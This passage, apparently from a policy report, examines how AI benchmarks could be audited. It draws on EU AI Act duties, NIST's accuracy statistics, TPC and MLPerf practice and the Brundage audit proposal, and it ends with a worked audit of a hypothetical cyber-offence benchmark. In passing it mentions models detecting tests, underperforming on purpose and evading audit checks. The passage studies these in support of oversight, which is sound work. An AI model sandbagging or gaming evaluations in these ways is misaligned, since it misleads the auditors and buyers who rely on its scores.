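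Enforcement of the high-risk rules will also depend on national authorities. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would serve as their contact point was August 2025, but only eight of the 27 member states had done so by March 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Does any duty fall on the benchmark maker?

A group that only writes and publishes a benchmark has no general duty under the Act to make it valid, correct its errors or disclose who paid for it. These rules would not have required SWE-Bench Pro's developers to answer the person who reported unsolvable items.

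A maker that charges for its test may have an obligation of its own once the high-risk duties begin. Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies tools or services "used or integrated in" a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider needs to comply. It isn't obvious that a benchmark is used "in" the system it tests, but a recital in the Act lists testing and evaluation among the purposes of such supplies. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts tools that the supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. RailDesk would probably be exempt if the association published all of it under such a licence, but perhaps not if the association sold access to a private set.

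Other duties could reach makers indirectly:

- **Through a customer's test data.** Under Article 10, the data that a provider uses to test a high-risk system must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. A provider that relies on someone else's benchmark will want evidence of this, and may insist on it in a contract.
- **Through a developer's safety report.** A developer that cites a benchmark under the Code must defend its validity. It will find this easier if the maker has published error margins and an account of how people checked the items.
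- **Through work as an evaluator.** A maker that runs its own test for a developer under the Code must meet the requirements on expertise, security and independence.
- **Through work for the Commission.** An appointed expert must declare its interests, and the Commission looks at its contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could be awkward for Epoch AI, Arena and Scale AI, all of which have sold services to developers.

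These pressures are strongest on the makers of tests that companies want to use for compliance. They have little effect on popular tests that companies quote only in advertisements, though a faulty score on one can still mislead buyers.

### NIST's draft practices and its two kinds of accuracy

The US guidance is meant for people who run tests, including developers, buyers and third-party evaluators. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three stages: define the objective and select benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. To follow them, the rail company would decide what it needs to know about a chatbot before looking at RailDesk, then record the settings it used and report how uncertain the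 score is.

Comments closed on 31 March. NIST appears not to have published a final version by early December, and the draft is voluntary. CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments, so only those that respondents released themselves are available. One respondent asked NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, used its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) to ask for advice on using results in certification and advice for readers without technical training. Neither comment comes from a large developer, and two are too few to show what most respondents wanted.

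In February, NIST published a companion report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. It distinguishes two quantities that people often confuse, according to NIST's *New Report*. **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test represents.

Suppose a chatbot always gets 350 of RailDesk's 500 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 100. Its expected score is 80% either way, but the uncertainty differs. For $n$ questions and $K$ runs, the standard errors are

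$$\text{benchmark: } \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}} \qquad \text{generalized: } \sqrt{\frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nK}}$$

Here $W$ measures how much the chatbot's results vary on the same question and $B$ how much its success rate varies between questions. In this example, $W$ is 0.05 and $B$ is 0.11:

| Standard error | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| On the 500 questions | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |
| On the wider set of questions | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |

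With ten runs, the company would know almost exactly how the chatbot does on RailDesk. It would know much less about how the chatbot does on other questions of the same kind, and would need to add questions to learn much more about that. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST found for some pairs on GPQA-Diamond.

NIST recommends considering a method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, a model's chance $p$ of answering correctly depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty:

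$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}.$$

NIST applied the method to results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. It often gave narrower error margins than averaging, but it required more assumptions about the data. The difficulty estimates can also help with an audit. On GPQA-Diamond, the questions that the question writers had labelled hard weren't reliably the ones that were hard for models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. An unusually difficult question may have a wrong reference answer, so it is a good one to check first.

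Generalized accuracy still doesn't establish external validity, because it estimates performance only on a wider set of questions like those in the test. It doesn't measure how well the chatbot handles travellers who leave out half the information it needs. The estimate can also be misleading if the maker didn't choose a representative set of questions, however many times the tester runs the test.

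### The international network's advice on choosing a benchmark

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, published further guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft and is also voluntary. Its definitions of what to measure closely resemble the Oxford checklist, but it adds a procedure for choosing among existing benchmarks.

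An evaluator should survey the public benchmarks, discard saturated ones when comparing leading models, and write down what each remaining benchmark is said to measure. The evaluator should then read some of the items and decide whether the test measures the target ability directly, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome. After that, the evaluator should check the difficulty, number and variety of the items, the risk of contamination, and the cost. If a program grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades.

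The network also warns evaluators not to adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final score. For RailDesk, that would leave 100 to 150 questions for the final score and raise the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4. The network notes that a large benchmark can use a smaller share for adjustment, and RailDesk's users would benefit from keeping more questions for the final score.

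The procedure doesn't include checking who paid for a benchmark or which developers have its answers, so an evaluator could have followed it and missed the main problem with FrontierMath. The guidance also excludes building new tests, interpreting results, testing safeguards and testing how a model tends to behave, which is what AILuminate measures. On AI agents, it only offers a few references to other work. It therefore covers ordinary question-and-answer tests best, but assessing many of the dangers that worry regulators requires other kinds of tests.

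### One safety benchmark under EU and NIST guidance

Suppose a university group builds LockTest, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which a model tries to break into simulated company computers. Acme, the chatbot developer from the earlier example, now has a model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. It wants to use LockTest in its safety report, and its model solves 30% of the tasks. The Code and the NIST documents would lead Acme to collect different evidence:

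| | EU Code of Practice | NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the risk is acceptable before release | Whatever objective the tester has defined |
| Performance of interest | What the model can do with an attacker's tools and skills | Accuracy on these 300 tasks, or on similar ones |
| Link to the outside world | How the simulated networks differ from real ones | How well the tasks represent the wider set |
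| Outside check | An independent evaluator, unless Acme is exempt | None required |
| Main reader | The AI Office | Anyone who uses the results |

For NIST's purposes, Acme could report 30% with a standard error of about 2.6 points and explain which kind of accuracy this describes. The AI Office would need to know more, because an attacker can try repeatedly and has to succeed only once. If the model had an independent 30% chance on every attempt at every task, it would solve about 97% of the tasks within ten tries, but if it always solved the same 90 tasks and never the others, it would still solve only 30%.

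A single run can't distinguish these cases, which have very different safety implications. NIST's method can if Acme runs each task several times, because it separates variation within a task from variation between tasks. Acme would then have to repeat the test with the tools an attacker would likely use and with the model's safeguards removed as far as possible. A precise average from the ordinary version of the model would satisfy much of NIST's guidance but could still badly understate the danger.

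### Cost and confidentiality

CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called the finished Code a disproportionate burden on AI companies. But the Code doesn't require developers to repeat assessments that are still valid, lets small companies submit less detailed reports, and requires less work for similarly safe models.

Staff costs are modest for a leading developer. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If three people spent 20 working days testing for each, the total would be 240 working days, or about a year's work for one person. Computing, repeated runs and specialist trials would add to the cost, possibly a great deal. Money is a tighter constraint for outside evaluators, and the international network admits that it doesn't know which practices they should put first when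 they can't afford them all.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Full access to a model's weights is risky because anyone who copies them has the model. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge this risk and require extra security for deeper access.

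While the rules were in draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) supported broad access for the Commission, arguing that rigorous, independent evaluation requires it. The final rules require experts to keep business secrets confidential and let a developer object to an expert who isn't independent. The Commission can demand a model's weights, but the access it requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It would have trouble justifying a demand for weights if evaluators could answer the question with ordinary access.

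These safeguards do more to answer the objection to showing secrets to a regulator than to justify keeping test results from the public. A signatory has to publish a summary of its safety report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. But the size of a benchmark, its error margins and the results of any audit are rarely trade secrets, so Acme could publish all of them for LockTest without revealing any tasks or anything about how its model works.

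## Who could audit: rules from computer performance testing and proposals for AI

Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators test a developer's model, but nobody has to audit the benchmarks those evaluators use. Database companies have accepted stricter rules for about three decades. Their consortium, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), maintains speed tests that imitate business systems, such as the one a wholesaler uses to handle orders. A company can't publish an official TPC result until someone outside the company has checked it.

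### How the TPC polices database tests

In *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, Shanley (1998) compares benchmarks to laws, which need police, lawyers and judges however well they are written. The TPC had learned this from experience. In 1993, critics accused Oracle of adding a special mode to its database that few customers would use but that made it look fast on a TPC test. Oracle correctly replied that no rule forbade this.

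The TPC then wrote such a rule, known as Clause 0. Tech Monitor reported that it required the tested product to be one that customers in the relevant market used or could buy. The TPC also made independent audits compulsory, where before it had only recommended them. A rule like Clause 0 would have barred Meta from earning a public rating with a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download.

TPC (2024) sets out the current procedure for its main tests:

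1. **The company chooses an auditor.** Auditors are individuals. A candidate normally has to score at least 85% on an exam, work alongside an existing auditor, pass an interview and win a vote of the members, who can later revoke the certification. The company picks someone from the approved list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly.
2. **The auditor checks the test.** This covers the hardware, software, prices and test runs. Where a rule is ambiguous, the auditor should take the conservative reading. Everything stays confidential until the company publishes.
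3. **The company discloses how it got the result.** On the day it announces the result, it must submit a full disclosure report with the source code, settings, prices and auditor's letter. Another member should be able to recreate the result from the report and its supporting files. Rivals may even copy the tuning for their own TPC tests.
4. **Rivals can challenge it.** For 60 days, any member can object to any aspect of the result. The company has seven days to reply. If that doesn't settle the matter, a seven-member board hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the members vote.

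A result fails if, for example, violations change its performance or price-performance figure by more than 2%. The TPC then withdraws it, and the company must stop using it in marketing. After a minor violation, the company has 30 days to publish an explanation that includes the size of the effect. A company can't avoid the review by withdrawing a result that looks doubtful.

Some of these rules look weak. The company picks and pays its own auditor, and board members can vote on cases involving their own employers. Fines for major policy violations range from $500 to $10,000, which is very little for a large technology company. But rivals get the full disclosure report and have the skill and motive to find mistakes in it, so a careless auditor risks public embarrassment.

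The TPC can publish almost everything about its tests because preparing for them is mostly legitimate. A database tuned to process orders faster for a test will also process them faster for customers. A chatbot trained on exam questions may have learned only the answers, which is a reason to keep an AI benchmark's questions secret. But rivals who can't read the questions can't catch a careless auditor, so it matters much more who chooses and pays that auditor.

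LDBC, a council that makes benchmarks for databases of connected data, also certifies individual auditors, and a database or cloud company typically commissions the audit. The TPC has a lighter procedure for some newer tests, including TPCx-AI, its test of machine-learning systems. According to TPC's *Submission Checklist*, a board of TPC members can check those results instead of an auditor. The board has at least three people, and nobody may review their own company's result.

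### MLPerf relies on rivals

MLPerf, a set of tests from MLCommons, measures how fast hardware can train and run AI models. Before each round of results comes out, the companies taking part inspect one another's code and records and can object. In the main division, they all run the same models and must reach a set accuracy, so a company can't win by making a model faster but worse.

MLPerf's rules forbid systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently, much as the TPC forbids products made for the test. In MLPerf's inference tests, participants also run extra checks that can reveal stored answers.

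The rules for those tests have allowed up to two full audits per round, one of a randomly chosen participant and one that the reviewers can request. The auditor gets two days with the hardware under a confidentiality agreement. If 20 companies take part, each has a 5% chance of being chosen for the random audit, so the main deterrent is the review by rivals.

That review is cheaper than hiring an auditor for every result, and it can catch errors before the public sees them. But a customer or a small company that hasn't entered the round can't take part in the review, and participants could be lenient with each other. The checks in both MLPerf and the TPC mainly establish whether a company ran the test properly, while an audit of an AI benchmark would also have to establish whether the test itself is any good.

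### Licences that forbid publishing results

In 1983, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published a comparison in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a term to its licence forbidding customers to publish test results without its consent. Other database companies adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses.

Such a clause can mislead buyers even when every published test is honest. If ten customers test a product and the vendor approves only the three best results for publication, the product will look much better to the public than it is.

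Vendors reasonably worry that a rival might set up their product badly. TPC lets a company submit a result for a competitor's product without permission, but holds the result back for 60 days so that members can object if the tester broke the rules or didn't make a good-faith effort to get the best result. This procedure doesn't override a DeWitt clause in the product's licence, though.

Outright bans on publishing test results don't seem to be a major obstacle for public AI models, since researchers and competing companies regularly publish poor scores for all the leading ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct limit, which is that terms of service meant to prevent misuse can also make honest evaluators fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. This is a particular problem for a benchmark like LockTest, because a company's filters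 could easily mistake its simulated break-ins for real attacks.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect evaluators who follow agreed practices for testing and disclosure. Developers could promise this protection without waiting for a law.

The closest equivalent to a DeWitt clause is more likely to appear in a private contract. Evaluators who get non-public access usually negotiate individual, confidential agreements, and developers can strongly influence what those evaluators test and publish. Evaluators should therefore disclose any limits on publication, as required by AEF-1, a recent standard for outside evaluations.

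### The January 2026 proposal for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to use confidential information to check AI developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Several co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate models and could gain work if such audits became standard.

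The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An audit of a single model can be correct and still mislead. For example, a company's public chatbot might be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

The proposal has four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can do | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
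|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of a model, read some internal documents and interview key staff | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Examine some model internals and training records, and repeat some of the company's tests | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
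| 3. High | Several years | Examine any model, system or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Inspect hardware and make unannounced visits, using several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered only the first achievable immediately. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

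To protect confidential material, auditors might work at the company's offices, use monitored computers or run tests in a sealed environment. The company shouldn't be able to watch those tests, because it could then prepare for the next audit. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute piloted a system designed to protect both the model and the test, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

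The proposed safeguards for independence are stricter than the TPC's. Lead auditors couldn't directly own shares in the company they audit, and their fee couldn't depend on the findings. Auditors would disclose financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting, and wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises US financial auditors, would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

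The small number of leading AI developers makes it hard for auditors to be independent. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10–15% of the firm's income. A firm that audited five AI developers for equal fees and did nothing else would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take clients outside this small group.

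### How much access an audit needs

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With **black-box** access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. With **grey-box** access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With **white-box** access, they can examine the whole model and train it further.

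Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and time to test it as separate matters. This is useful for benchmark audits, because deeper access to the model isn't always what the auditor needs:

| The auditor's question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Are the test items sound? | The items, answers and grading program; no access to a model |
| Did the model earn the reported score? | Black-box access to the exact version, with the original settings and prompts |
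| Had the model seen the items? | A search of its training data; word probabilities can provide further clues |
| Did it underperform on purpose? | Grey- or white-box access, ideally with permission to train the model further |

The first audit of SWE-Bench Pro required only the benchmark's items and public records of models' attempts. Full access to a model's weights would not have revealed wrong reference answers.

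Deeper access has risks. For instance, someone who sees enough word probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most such risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. A company can also let evaluators run certain analyses without giving them a copy of the model.

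Time may be harder for auditors to get. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor could rerun a short question-and-answer test in that time but would struggle to investigate why hundreds of long programming tasks had failed.

### Extending the proposal to benchmarks

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to make sure that tests measure what they claim to and reflect real use, but their audits would cover only AI developers. Nobody would audit a university group whose faulty benchmark misled a dozen developers.

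The proposal would therefore have to cover benchmark makers and leaderboard operators. Its standards would have to require correct answers, fair grading, disclosure of funding and access, and prompt correction of errors. It would also have to go beyond safety and security, because a company choosing a chatbot may rely on a general test of coding or office work.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when something important changes. For a benchmark, that could be a leak, a new version of the grading software or a deal that gives one developer the answers. A leaderboard could show the date of the last audit and remove its seal of approval after such a change.

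Cost is less of a problem than the table of assurance levels suggests, because checking a benchmark is a much smaller job than checking a company. For RailDesk, two clerks could each check 100 randomly chosen questions in about 17 hours in total. If they found no faults, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 500 questions were faulty. Reviewing the grading program, the contracts and the scores would take longer, but should still cost much less than $300,000. Programming tasks take much longer to check, so auditing them would cost more.

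### What model developers accept

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". According to its report, outsiders can confirm a developer's findings, test a model with their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks, which complements but doesn't replace the developer's own safety work.

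The Forum disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly over who controls the audit. In the Forum's account, developers decide when outside assessment would be most useful and how deep it should go, and assessors get "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen an investigation when they find something suspicious. An auditor who has to say in advance which documents are necessary may never learn that a more revealing one exists.

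The Forum points out that qualified assessors are scarce, that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing, and that a developer may be unable to share the necessary tools without exposing trade secrets. These are good reasons to limit the size of an audit or control where it happens, but they don't explain why the developer should decide whether one takes place.

The Forum endorses something close to a benchmark audit, a "methodology review" in which outsiders check whether a test measures the ability that matters. They might ask whether a test of knowledge about dangerous microbes shows that a model could help build a biological weapon or only that it knows microbiology. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests often reveals errors in how the developer ran or scored them. However, its report excludes general performance tests, so it doesn't commit developers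 to accepting audits of the scores they advertise.

### A pooled fund to pay evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On annual spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million.

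An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum standards for assessors and rotate assessors so that nobody worked with the same company for too long. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie point to Enron, whose auditor earned millions consulting for the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

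A fund would end direct payments from companies to auditors, but auditors would still depend on the companies to some extent. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, so the first money would come from the companies being assessed. If contributions stayed voluntary, a large company could threaten to stop contributing after a bad report. Multi-year commitments would reduce that risk, and a legal duty to contribute would reduce it more.

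A tiny part of such a fund could pay for benchmark audits. One percent of a $10 million contribution would cover 1,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, more than twice the hours Scale AI's engineers needed for the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Six possible auditors

The six kinds of auditor have different strengths:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Skill | Funding | Power to compel correction |
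|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark maker | High: has the items, answers and grading program | Low: faults embarrass it | High | Often low after the original grant | High: can correct its own test |
| Model developer | High for its own models, low for rivals' | Low: competes on the test | High | High | Low: can only criticise or abandon the test |
| Academics | High for public items, low for private ones | Fairly high, depending on their funding | High, but varied | Low | Low: mostly publicity |
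| Commercial evaluator | Medium: depends on contracts | Low to medium: may have developers as customers | High | Medium to high | Medium: can drop a test from its rankings |
| Government body | High where the law provides it | High from companies, lower from politicians | Medium: struggles to match industry pay | Medium | High over developers in the EU, low over benchmark makers |
| Accredited auditor | High, if contracts guarantee it | Medium if the audited party pays, high if a fund does | High, if accreditation is strict | Medium | Medium: can refuse approval |

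A benchmark's maker is the obvious party to repair it, as Scale AI did with SWE-Bench Pro, but only after others pressed it to. AI developers can spot faults quickly because they run these tests all the time. That made OpenAI's two audits valuable, though the company could choose which benchmarks to examine. Academics are the most likely to take on investigations that no company wants to fund.

An accredited auditor paid from a pooled fund is the best choice for private benchmarks, because it can have both access and independence. The auditor's refusal to approve a test will matter only if others act on it. For example, leaderboards could decline to list unaudited scores, and a regulator could refuse to accept them in safety reports. Other researchers should still be free to challenge an approved test, since the TPC's experience suggests that auditors do better when informed critics can check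 their work.

### An audit with confidential items and a disputed finding

Suppose the university group behind LockTest keeps its 300 tasks secret, and Acme, the chatbot developer, reports that its model solved 90 of them, or 30%. Acme has promised extra safeguards if the score reaches 35%. A pooled fund appoints an accredited auditor with no ties to either side. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what she will check and what would count as a fault.

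The model runs in a sealed environment on Acme's computers. Acme can't record the tasks, and the auditor can't copy the model. The university, the auditor and Acme agree in advance on what will become public:

| Subject | What the auditor sees | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 300, with the answers | The number and types of tasks, and a few retired examples |
| Grading | The complete program | Each kind of fault and its effect on the score |
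| Model | Its answers and actions, but not its weights | Its name, version and test settings |
| Training data | The results of a search on Acme's computers | The number of matches, and how many planted passages the search missed |
| Money | The relevant contracts | Who paid whom, and who has had access to the tasks |

The auditor has two security specialists examine 100 tasks chosen at random. They find that the grading program accepts only one way of proving that a break-in succeeded. The auditor corrects the program and runs it on the saved records of all 300 attempts. Eighteen failures become passes, which raises the score to 108 out of 300, or 36%.

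Acme gets seven days to respond to the draft. It disputes 12 of the 18 changes, arguing that the model got into the computer but didn't retrieve the file the task required. To argue this, Acme needs to know how the tasks were worded, so two employees who don't train models read the 12 records in a supervised room under a confidentiality agreement. They can't take copies, and the university will retire those tasks afterwards.

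The auditor reconsiders but keeps her decision, so the case goes to three specialists who have no ties to her, Acme or the university. Acme can't delay publication by appealing. While the specialists deliberate, the public report gives the score as 32–36%, depending on the outcome of the appeal, and notes that Acme originally reported 30%.

The panel sides with Acme on four tasks and with the auditor on eight. The final score is 104 out of 300, or 34.7%, just below Acme's limit of 35%. But the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 40%, so the model's true success rate on tasks like these could be above the limit. Acme would be wise to add the safeguards, particularly since the EU's Code calls for a margin that covers measurement error.

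The published report includes the panel's reasons in general terms and a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The university has 30 days to correct the grading program, regrade every developer's saved attempts and notify all the developers on the same day. If it refuses, the auditor withdraws her approval of LockTest, and the AI Office has to decide whether Acme can still rely on the test in its safety report.
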